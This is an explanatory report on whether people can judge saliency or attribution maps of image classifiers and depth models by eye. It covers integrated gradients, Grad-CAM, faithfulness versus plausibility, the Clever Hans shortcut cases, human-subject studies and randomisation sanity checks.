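# Checking explanations of machine predictions by eye when people cannot judge the answer

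## Predictions, explanations and what a person must know to check them

An image model is a program that takes a picture and returns a prediction about it, such as the name of an object, a diagnosis or a distance. Nearly all current image models are neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights inside the network until its predictions are mostly right, but nobody writes down the rule the network ends up applying, so researchers try to explain its predictions afterwards. For pictures, the usual explanation is an attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap), a second image that scores each pixel of the input by how much it supposedly contributed to the model's output. People usually judge such a map by looking at whether the bright parts are in sensible places, which this report calls the check by eye.

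A model labels a photograph "dog", and the attribution map is bright over the animal's head. Most people would approve this map in about a second. For a photograph of a room, a model estimates that the far wall is 4.2 metres from the camera, and the map is bright along the edge where the wall meets the floor, on part of a chair, and on a patch of ceiling. This map is hard to react to at all, because it isn't obvious whether a chair is a reasonable thing to rely on or whether the door frame would have been better.

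### Answer, evidence and process

A viewer could bring three kinds of knowledge to these maps. A viewer who knows the right answer can tell from the picture whether the prediction is correct. A viewer who knows the evidence can identify the features of the picture that support that answer. A viewer who knows the process knows what the model computed.

A viewer looking at the dog knows the answer and can point to the evidence (muzzle, ears, fur). Judging the distance to the wall is an example of monocular depth estimation, the task of predicting the distance from the camera at every pixel of a single photograph. The output is an image of these distances, called a depth map. Two cameras side by side would allow triangulation, but one photograph does not. Cirillo, Schiavella and colleagues (2025) write in *Shedding Light on Depth* that the model has to infer depth from the scene, the surrounding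 objects and the context. People do something similar without being able to list what they used. A viewer will agree that the wall is "about four metres" away, would probably not object to 4.7, and will struggle to say which pixels justify either number. Predictions such as a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina are even harder to check, because a doctor looking at the picture knows neither the answer nor what would count as evidence for it.

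| Prediction | Right answer | Evidence for it | Process in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | Known at a glance | Easy to point to | Unknown |
| Wall at 4.2 metres | Known roughly | Hard to state | Unknown |
| Sex from a retinal photograph | Not visible to a person | Unknown | Unknown |

The last column, which covers what an explanation is about, has the same entry in every row. Outside help with the answer doesn't fill it in. A laser scanner can establish how far away the wall is, and a medical record can establish the patient's sex, but neither shows which pixels the model used. In the check by eye, viewers compare the map with the evidence they would have cited, and treat a match as information about how the model made its prediction.

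That inference assumes that a model that gets the right answers gets them from the right evidence. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Its networks predicted well how authentic people would judge an image to be, but their attribution maps did not identify the cues behind the human ratings, and the VGG networks succeeded mainly by tracking image quality. Inconsistent maps could in principle be due to flaws in the maps themselves. The VGG result is harder to dismiss, because those networks got their right answers largely from something other than authenticity.

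People also want different things from an explanation as their own knowledge runs out. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three purposes, depending on how the model compares with people. When the model is weaker, explanations help researchers find its failures. When it is on a par with people, they should help users trust it appropriately. When it is much stronger, they teach people to make better decisions. But people will learn little from these explanations if they accept only the ones that match what they already believe.

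### How to compute an attribution map

It helps to start with a model small enough to work by hand. Suppose a picture has three grey pixels, with brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the model's score for "dog" is

$$F(x) = x_1 + 4x_2 - 2x_3 + 0.5.$$

For the picture $x = (0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0.3)$, the score is $0.9 + 0.4 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.2$. One reasonable way to decide which pixel mattered most is to compare the sizes of the weights, 1, 4 and 2, and pick the second pixel, because a small change in its brightness changes the score most.

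Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin from a linear score of this kind and carry the idea over to real networks. A deep network's score is nowhere near linear overall, but close to any particular picture a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that linear function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. Their map takes the size of the derivative at each pixel and, for a colour picture, keeps the largest of the three colour channels:

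$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ij,c}} \right|$$

Here $S$ is the score for the class, $I$ is the image, $i$ and $j$ are the pixel's row and column, and $c$ runs over the colour channels. A single backward pass through the network produces all the derivatives, so the map takes very little computation.

A derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change in the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the gradient map gives no credit to the only input.

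Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline picture $x'$ that stands for "nothing there" (usually all black), fades it gradually into the real picture, and collects the derivatives along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ tracks the fade, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real picture. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance travelled, 2, gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

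In the three-pixel model the derivatives never change, so each pixel's integrated gradient is simply its weight times its distance from the baseline.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weight | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Gradient map | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | −0.1 | −3.6 | 1.4 |

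The highest value is on pixel 2 in the gradient map, on pixel 1 with a black baseline and on pixel 3 with a white one. The arithmetic is correct. The black-baseline row adds up to 0.7, which is 1.2 minus the black picture's score of 0.5, and the white-baseline row adds up to −2.3, which is 1.2 minus the white picture's 3.5. Pixel 3 gets a positive value against white because it is dark and the model penalises brightness there. So even someone who fully understands this trivial model cannot say which pixel mattered most without specifying what the picture is being compared with.

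The choice of baseline also affects explanations of ordinary photographs. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero for every fully black pixel, so the fully black parts of a black dog get no credit, however heavily the model depends on them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the whole family of methods and conclude that all of them make assumptions of this sort. They don't consider dependence on the baseline a defect in itself, provided researchers state which baseline they used.

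Grad-CAM, the method that Selvaraju and colleagues introduced, works from inside the network. It applies to convolutional networks, whose layers turn a picture into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each registering where in the picture some learned pattern turns up. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map in the last convolutional layer, $y^c$ the score for class $c$, and $Z$ the number of cells in the grid. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, the average derivative of the score over all the cells:

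$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets the negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The resulting map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over the photograph as a soft blob. But the map depends strongly on the class. For a picture of a dog and a cat, the "cat" map covers only the cat and the "dog" map only the dog. Guided backpropagation, a sharper method based on pixel gradients, gave nearly the same image for both classes.

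The averaging step, however, discards information about where in the grid the derivative was large. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying derivatives and feature maps cell by cell instead. It proves that, for convolutional networks ending in one fully connected layer, the resulting map reflects the locations that the model used. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a model labelled a photograph "potted plant". The Grad-CAM map suggests that the plant alone was responsible, but the HiResCAM map shows that other parts of the image also contributed. A viewer judging by appearance would very likely have preferred the Grad-CAM map.

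All of these methods take the derivative of a single number. For a classifier, this is the class score. A depth network outputs a number for every pixel, so someone has to choose a single number to explain. Cirillo and colleagues use the mean of all the predicted depths.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The potted plant illustrates a distinction that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and that also applies to images. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of the reasons, and believes that the account describes the model's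 reasoning.

Their position on the check by eye is blunt. People cannot judge faithfulness, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary", and so human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility and nothing else. They also rule out scoring explanations against human-provided correct labels, since a good method has to explain wrong predictions too. This seems right for any network of realistic size. (The three-pixel model is an exception, but only because anyone can read its weights.)

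An explanation can improve people's decisions even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is correct, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. All of these highlighted maps would be false, but users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking ones, and their decisions would improve.

Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree rather than as all or nothing, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and Selvaraju and colleagues concede that a fully faithful explanation would arguably be the entire description of the model.

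Measuring a map's faithfulness requires an experiment on the model. A perturbation test alters the pixels that the map ranks highest, such as by blacking them out, and records how much the model's output changes. If the map is faithful, the output should change a lot, and it should hardly change when the lowest-ranked pixels are altered instead.

Plausibility can rise without any clear gain on such tests. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to tell three types of brain tumour apart on 3,064 MRI slices, then trained a second version with an added incentive to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The second version's maps were better by a radiologist's standard, with the brightest pixel falling inside the tumour in 36.02% of cases,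 up from 27.24%. The perturbation scores were mixed. The score for restoring pixels to a baseline picture in the map's order improved from 0.73 to 0.78, the score for removing them worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 (lower is better), and a test that removed whole regions gave 0.57 for both versions.

The study used one dataset, one network design and one random seed, and the differences in the perturbation scores are about as large as their spread across the five test splits. So it shows that the maps' move onto the tumour is poor evidence that they became more faithful, but it doesn't show that they became less faithful. Earlier work had also shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from parts of the scan outside the tumour. If these networks were doing that, a map that stayed off the tumour could have been the more accurate one.

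*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) makes this point more generally about breast MRI, noting that a faithful map can be clinically uninformative when the model relies on a confounder, a feature that merely accompanies the disease in the data. An odd-looking map may therefore mean that the method has misrepresented the model, or that the model really does use odd evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues say that none of the empirical evaluations they could think of separated the two. In one of their photographs, of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients attributes the prediction to the leaf as well as the insect. That may be an error, or the leaf may really have helped. A viewer who knows what a butterfly looks like will at least notice the leaf and wonder about it. With the wall at 4.2 metres, the viewer has no firm expectation about whether the chair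 or the patch of ceiling should count as evidence.

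## How the check by eye works for familiar objects, and how well

A person who approves the dog's attribution map in about a second has taken four steps without noticing. They name the object in the photograph, recall where the evidence for it usually lies (for a dog, mostly the head), compare the bright parts of the map with that expectation, and draw a conclusion about the model from the match or mismatch. The first two steps require only the photograph and the viewer's knowledge of dogs. The viewer first uses information about the model in the comparison, and that information comes only from the map.

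Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, break the process down in nearly the same way. In one example, a map covers a beagle well, so the viewer concludes that the model predicts "beagle", when it actually predicts "grass". Their experiment tested only the comparison step. They asked people whether a Grad-CAM map lined up with an object, meaning that it covered most of the object, stayed mostly inside it and included its most characteristic parts. The answers depended partly on how the software drew the map. People used the gradations in a heatmap or a set of contour lines, which a plain mask of important and unimportant pixels doesn't have. They also accepted maps that spilled over the object's edge more readily than maps that covered only part of the object.

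The preference for maps that cover the whole object could mislead viewers. If a classifier recognises dogs by their ears, a faithful map covers only the ears, and viewers will tend to rate it lower for leaving out the rest of the animal. They would probably prefer a vaguer map that covers the whole dog and some of the carpet.

### Two unknowns in one look

The viewer knows neither whether the model relies on the animal nor whether the map is faithful, and has to judge both from a single look. This is a deeper problem for the viewer's conclusion than the drawing style.

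| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the animal | Bright on the animal; the viewer rightly approves | Bright anywhere; if it misses the animal, the viewer blames a sound model |
| Model relies on the background | Bright on the background; the viewer finds the fault | Bright anywhere; if it lands on the animal, the viewer approves a faulty model |

A map that is bright on the animal rules out only one of the four cases, a faithful map of a model that relies on the background. A map that is bright on the background likewise rules out only a faithful map of a model that relies on the animal.

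To conclude anything more, the viewer has to make an assumption about one of the unknowns. Someone auditing a model usually assumes that the map is faithful, and so treats a map in the wrong place as evidence of a fault in the model. Someone developing an explanation method would blame the method for the same map, because they usually assume that an accurate model must be using the object. Either assumption can be reasonable, but the viewer needs evidence for it beyond how the map looks. The case at the bottom right of the table is the most dangerous, because nobody who sees the map has a reason to investigate.

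### The snow and the copyright tag

The check by eye has had some successes. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

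The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with explanations from LIME, a method that hides patches of a picture in different combinations and fits a weighted sum to the resulting changes in the prediction. Afterwards, they answered the same questions.

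| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve students had already suspected the snow from the photographs alone. The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how many more would have spotted it on a second look at the same ten photographs. Still, the increase from 12 to 25 seems too large for a second look to explain.

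The more serious limitation is that the case was easy. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that this was a simple two-way classifier with an obvious bias, and doubt that the result carries over to more complex ones. People already know that snow is not part of a wolf. Snow also fills a large, continuous area that a map can cover, and it drove practically every prediction. The experimenters had removed the two unknowns by building in the fault themselves. The students were right to believe the explanations, but they could not check this from what they saw.

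Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that feeds a statistical summary of small patches of the picture to a linear model. The two were about equally good at detecting horses, with average precision (a standard accuracy score for detecting a class) of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

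Their attribution maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the model and divides it among the inputs at each stage, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. The network's maps were bright on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps were often brightest in the lower left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. About 20% of the horse photographs in the collection had such a tag, and the people who assembled the benchmark had not noticed.

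Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are experiments on the model, and they would show that it depends on the tag even without a map. The map helped them choose where to cut, which is valuable in a collection of 9,963 photographs that nobody goes through one by one.

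The network also had a fault. It accepts only square pictures, so the software pads the others by repeating the pixels along the border. In aeroplane photographs this padding is mostly uniform blue, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". A manual inspection of maps for all 20 classes missed this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only after software grouped the maps by similarity across the whole dataset and the aeroplane maps separated into distinct clusters. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

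The difference between the tag and the padding probably depends on what a viewer expects. People can name a copyright tag and know that it is irrelevant to horses. A strip of blue at the edge of an aeroplane photograph looks like sky, and most people would accept a map that highlights a bit of sky.

### Scoring the match with object outlines

Looking through maps is slow, so researchers have automated the comparison. Many datasets come with boxes or outlines that people have drawn around the objects, and these can stand in for the viewer's expectation. The pointing game takes the brightest pixel of each map and counts a hit if it lies on the object:

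$$\text{pointing game score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

Akter and colleagues' figure for how often the brightest pixel fell inside the tumour is a score of this kind. Relevance mass accuracy uses the whole map instead. It is the share of the map's total brightness that lies inside the object's outline:

$$\text{relevance mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{object}} R_p}{\sum_{p \in \text{image}} R_p}$$

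Here $R_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, which is never negative. Suppose a map's values add up to 100, with 10 at a single pixel on the dog's nose, 20 across the rest of the dog, and 70 spread thinly over the background. This map scores a hit in the pointing game, but its relevance mass accuracy is only 0.3. A map can also score a miss with a high relevance mass accuracy, if nearly all of the brightness is on the dog but the brightest pixel is just outside its outline.

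Relevance mass accuracy is easier to achieve for large objects. If the dog fills 60% of the picture, a completely uniform map gets 0.6. To measure how heavily the horse classifiers relied on context, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a ratio that avoids this problem:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's box}}{\text{average positive relevance per pixel inside it}}$$

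The averages include only pixels with positive relevance. A uniform map gives $\mu = 1$ for an object of any size, and higher values mean more of the evidence comes from the background. By this measure, the Fisher vector classifier used context much more than the network did for most classes. It recognised boats largely by the water at the bottom of the picture. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it labelled the photograph "aeroplane".

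An outline makes the comparison faster and more consistent, but it doesn't show whether the map is faithful or whether the model uses the object. Lapuschkin and colleagues assumed that the maps were faithful and used the ratio to judge the models. Researchers who rank explanation methods with the pointing game instead assume that the model uses the object. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reject that assumption in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, because classifiers often rely on features that people would not. The assumption is false for the horse classifier whenever the tag decided the prediction. In those cases, a faithful map would score a miss, and an unfaithful one that happened to land on the horse would score a hit.

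A similar oddity appears in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* by Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025). They scored three methods with the energy pointing game, which is relevance mass accuracy with boxes instead of outlines. Guided backpropagation got 0.44, LIME 0.41 and Grad-CAM 0.39. The highest score went to the method whose "cat" and "dog" maps were nearly identical. Such a map can fall neatly on an animal without showing why the model chose one label over the other.

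### How much a plausible map should count

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the check by eye as a number. Let $p$ be the probability that the map is faithful before anyone looks at it, $a$ the share of faithful maps that look plausible, and $b$ the share of unfaithful maps that look plausible. After the viewer has found the map plausible, the probability that it is faithful is

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{plausible}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1 - p)\,b}.$$

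Suppose that 100 of 200 maps are faithful, so that $p = 0.5$, and that 80 of the faithful maps look plausible. If only 10 of the unfaithful maps look plausible, 90 maps pass the check, and a map that passes has a probability of 80/90, or 0.89, of being faithful. If 60 of the unfaithful maps look plausible, 140 maps pass, and the probability is only 80/140, or 0.57.

| Unfaithful maps that look plausible | Probability of faithfulness after a plausible map | After an implausible map |
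|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row the two rates are equal, so looking at the map does not help a viewer judge whether it is faithful. This happens when the viewer has no expectation about where the evidence should lie, as with many depth predictions. The viewer may still approve some maps and reject others, but has no basis for approving faithful maps more often than unfaithful ones.

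So the value of the check depends on $b$, and there are reasons to think $b$ is often high. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) observes that gradient-based methods naturally emphasise edges, which also catch the human eye. The resulting maps tend to agree with people's experience whether or not they reflect anything about the model. Randomisation tests, which scramble the model and check whether the map changes, can expose this problem. Photographers also often put their subject in the middle, so a method that always drew a blob in the centre would look fairly good on many photographs.

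The 80% figure for $a$ is also somewhat doubtful, because it assumes that models mostly rely on what viewers expect. For the wolf classifier, faithful maps highlight the snow and look wrong. If only 20% of faithful maps look plausible, while 60% of unfaithful ones do, then a plausible map has a 0.25 probability of being faithful, which is lower than before anyone looked. The check by eye can therefore mislead viewers about the models that most need checking.

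Looking at more maps helps less when the same method produces them all, as is usually the case, because faithfulness depends largely on the method. With rates of 80% and 60%, ten plausible maps in a row would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.95 if each map were separate evidence. But if the method draws the outlines of whatever is in the picture, the other nine maps add no evidence to the first.

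Measuring $a$ and $b$ directly would require knowing which maps are faithful. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured a related quantity, how well people's approval separates a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones, in 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation, but not the name of the predicted class, and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for bird species, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ordinary objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

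The same formula works for these percentages, with "the prediction is correct" in place of "the map is faithful". If the probability that the prediction is correct starts at 0.5, a participant's approval raises it to 0.52 for the birds and 0.56 for the ordinary objects. As expected, the gain is larger for the ordinary objects, where viewers have better expectations, but the two studies also used different models and pictures, so the comparison is only weak evidence that expectations explain the difference.

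*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE*'s fine-grained ratings as unreliable because people differ greatly when they put numbers on vague concepts. Its other criticisms concern prototype models, which explain a prediction by matching parts of the picture to patches from training images. In another of Kim and colleagues' tasks, which doesn't depend on such ratings, participants saw four possible predictions for a photograph, each with its own map but no class name, and picked the one they thought was correct.

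The maps helped participants a good deal, but only when the model was right. With Grad-CAM and bird photographs, participants picked the correct class 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, against 25% for guessing. Kim and colleagues also asked which of the four classes the model had predicted, and when the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 53.6% of the time. So the maps carried some information about which class the model had predicted, but participants couldn't tell from them whether that prediction was correct.

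### What people can predict after seeing maps

Asking people to name the model's output is a form of forward simulation, in which participants see some of a model's predictions and explanations and then predict its output on new inputs. This tests understanding better than asking whether a map looks right, because a viewer who likes a misleading map will make wrong predictions. It also has a correct answer even when the model is mistaken, because participants are predicting the model's output rather than what the picture shows.

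Leavitt and Morcos report an early result, from 2017, in which attribution maps did not improve people's predictions about a network that answered questions about pictures. Alqaraawi and colleagues found a small benefit in 2020. Their 64 participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar examples from the training data, six that the network had got right and six that it had got wrong. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph itself.

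Participants with maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, and those without 55.1% (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, this is less than one extra correct answer per person. Across all participants, 79.4% of predictions were correct when the network had correctly found the animal. Predictions were worse than guessing when it had reported an animal that wasn't there (46.9%) or missed one that was (36.7%). People expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. The study was too small, and its selection of photographs too limited, to show whether maps help people anticipate particular kinds of error.

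The maps had a much larger effect on what participants talked about. When participants were asked which features the network was sensitive to, things that a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or outlines, made up 83.9% of the features mentioned by people who had seen maps, compared with 54.6% for people who had not. The group without maps more often mentioned the background or the colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may distract people from properties such as contrast and lighting, which affect a network's output but have no specific location in the picture.

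Colin and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,150 participants and found that the benefit depends on the task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples and then predicted the model's answer for seven new photographs. They saw no maps during the tests, because a map that gave away the answer would otherwise get a perfect score. Six groups each saw a different kind of attribution map while learning, and a seventh saw no maps. An eighth saw a control map that marked whatever stood out in the photograph, regardless of the model, in case any colourful picture made people pay more attention.

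The first of the three tasks was a version of the wolf and husky problem. The second used leaves from the birch and spindle families, which people can't tell apart by leaf shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes that an ImageNet classifier often confused. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds.

| Task | No maps | Control maps | Best attribution method |
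|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky | 61.6 | 58.6 | 82.5 (Grad-CAM) |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2 | 76.7 | 85.0 (SmoothGrad) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9 | 56.1 | 60.0 (plain gradient) |

The wolf result repeats Ribeiro and colleagues' finding, with the control groups their study lacked. Participants did significantly better with maps from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture) or occlusion (which covers parts of the picture and records how the score changes) than with no maps.

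The leaves are a more interesting case because few of the participants, who were ordinary people recruited online, could have known where the evidence for a birch leaf should lie. They had no real way to judge whether a map looked right. But because the maps marked parts that people could see and recognise again, such as the veins or the margin, participants could learn which parts to attend to and apply this to the next leaf. The gain of about ten percentage points suggests that an explanation can be useful to people who can't judge its plausibility, as long as they have some other way to find out whether what they learned is true.

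None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues looked at several possible reasons and found that the maps were no less faithful than on the other tasks, by a perturbation test, and no more complicated. The explanation that fitted best was that the highlighted regions looked very similar in the two species. If the maps highlight the ears of both foxes, people can see that the model relies on the ears but can't tell whether it is responding to a pointed ear, a broad one or something about the fur. This explanation rests on a correlation across three tasks, so it is more of a good hypothesis than an established fact.

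Perturbation scores were also a poor guide to which methods helped participants. On the wolf and leaf tasks, some of the best-scoring methods were among the least useful. Kares and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2025, with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw maps from one method, either Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps, estimated the classifier's accuracy on that class, and predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

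Participants with Grad-CAM maps did best. Their accuracy estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for guided backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. They misjudged 37% of the individual photographs, compared with 39% and 40%, though the difference between 37% and 39% was not statistically significant. Yet guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical metrics. There was no group without maps, so the results show which maps were more useful but not whether any of them was better than none. The classifier was a ResNet50, a convolutional network from 2015, and the earlier studies also used convolutional networks, so the results may not carry over to newer designs.

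Of the seven metrics, the energy pointing game was most consistently associated with good estimates. Participants judged a class more accurately when its maps fell on the object, at least with Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Kim and colleagues had found almost no correlation between scores of this kind and people's confidence in a prediction. The tasks differ enough for both results to be right, but with only 12 classes, a few unusual classes could easily account for the newer result. In the final questionnaires, Kares and colleagues' participants reported similar trust and satisfaction whichever kind of map they had seen.

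## Tests of whether a plausible explanation is true of the model

People can't tell by looking at a map whether a different model would have produced the same one. An experimenter can test this by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, which destroys everything it learned in training. A map of what the network learned should then change too. If the new map still clearly outlines a dog, the clear outline in the original map was not evidence about the trained network.

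Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built two randomisation tests on this idea, one that scrambles the model's weights and one that scrambles the training labels. Neither test requires anyone to say where the evidence in a picture should be.

### Scrambling the weights and the labels

The test on the weights has four steps.

1. Compute the map for a photograph with the trained network.
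2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map for the same photograph again.
3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare the map from each stage with the original.

This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. In a variant of the test, the experimenters scrambled one layer at a time and left the others intact, to see which layers a map depends on.

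Their main measure of similarity was Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the pixels of each map from highest to lowest and compares the ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps, and $n$ is the number of pixels. The result is 1 if both maps have the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Adebayo and colleagues calculated it once with signed values and once with absolute values, and the choice greatly affected the results.

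The three-pixel model from the start of this report shows why. Suppose scrambling changes its weights from 1, 4 and −2 to −3, 2 and 1. With a black baseline, each pixel's integrated gradient is its brightness times its weight.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients, trained weights | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, scrambled weights | −2.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

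The order of the pixels by signed value reverses from one row to the other, and the rank correlation is −1. By size alone, the order is pixel 1, pixel 3, pixel 2 in both rows, and the correlation is 1, so a viewer who sees only the sizes would conclude that nothing important had changed. In the plain gradient map, the sizes change from 1, 4 and 2 to 3, 2 and 1, a correlation of −0.5.

With only three pixels, another random draw could easily give a different result. In a real picture the effect is systematic, because bright pixels tend to get large products whatever the weights are, and black pixels always get zero. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed picture by random numbers instead of the gradient, the structure of the picture dominated the result.

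| Method | Map after scrambling the weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Passes |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Looks similar, but the signs are unrelated | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation) | Hardly changes | Fails |

In one example, the integrated-gradients map for a photograph of a junco still showed a recognisable outline of the bird after the weights in several blocks of the network had been randomised.

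In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of a model trained to diagnose CT scans. If someone assigned the diagnoses at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations could not have depended on the relation between a scan and its diagnosis.

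On handwritten digits, the maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed considerably. Guided backpropagation's maps changed too, but most of the digit still had positive values. The digit also remained clearly visible in the integrated-gradients maps, and Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

These results suggest that a plausible map can be weak evidence of what a network has learned. Suppose viewers approve 80% of a method's maps from trained networks and 75% of its maps from scrambled ones. With equal numbers of both, approval raises the probability that a map came from a trained network only from 0.50 to 0.52 (80/155). Adebayo and colleagues didn't collect approval rates, but for guided backpropagation the two rates could hardly differ much.

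### A convincing map from no model at all

An edge detector is an image-processing program that marks sharp changes in brightness, with no training and no model. Given a photograph of a dog, it draws the muzzle, the ears and the outline of the body, which a viewer would also cite as evidence for "dog". Adebayo and colleagues put edge-detector pictures beside attribution maps and found some of the maps strikingly similar. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants looked most like the edge detector's pictures, and scrambling also affected these methods least.

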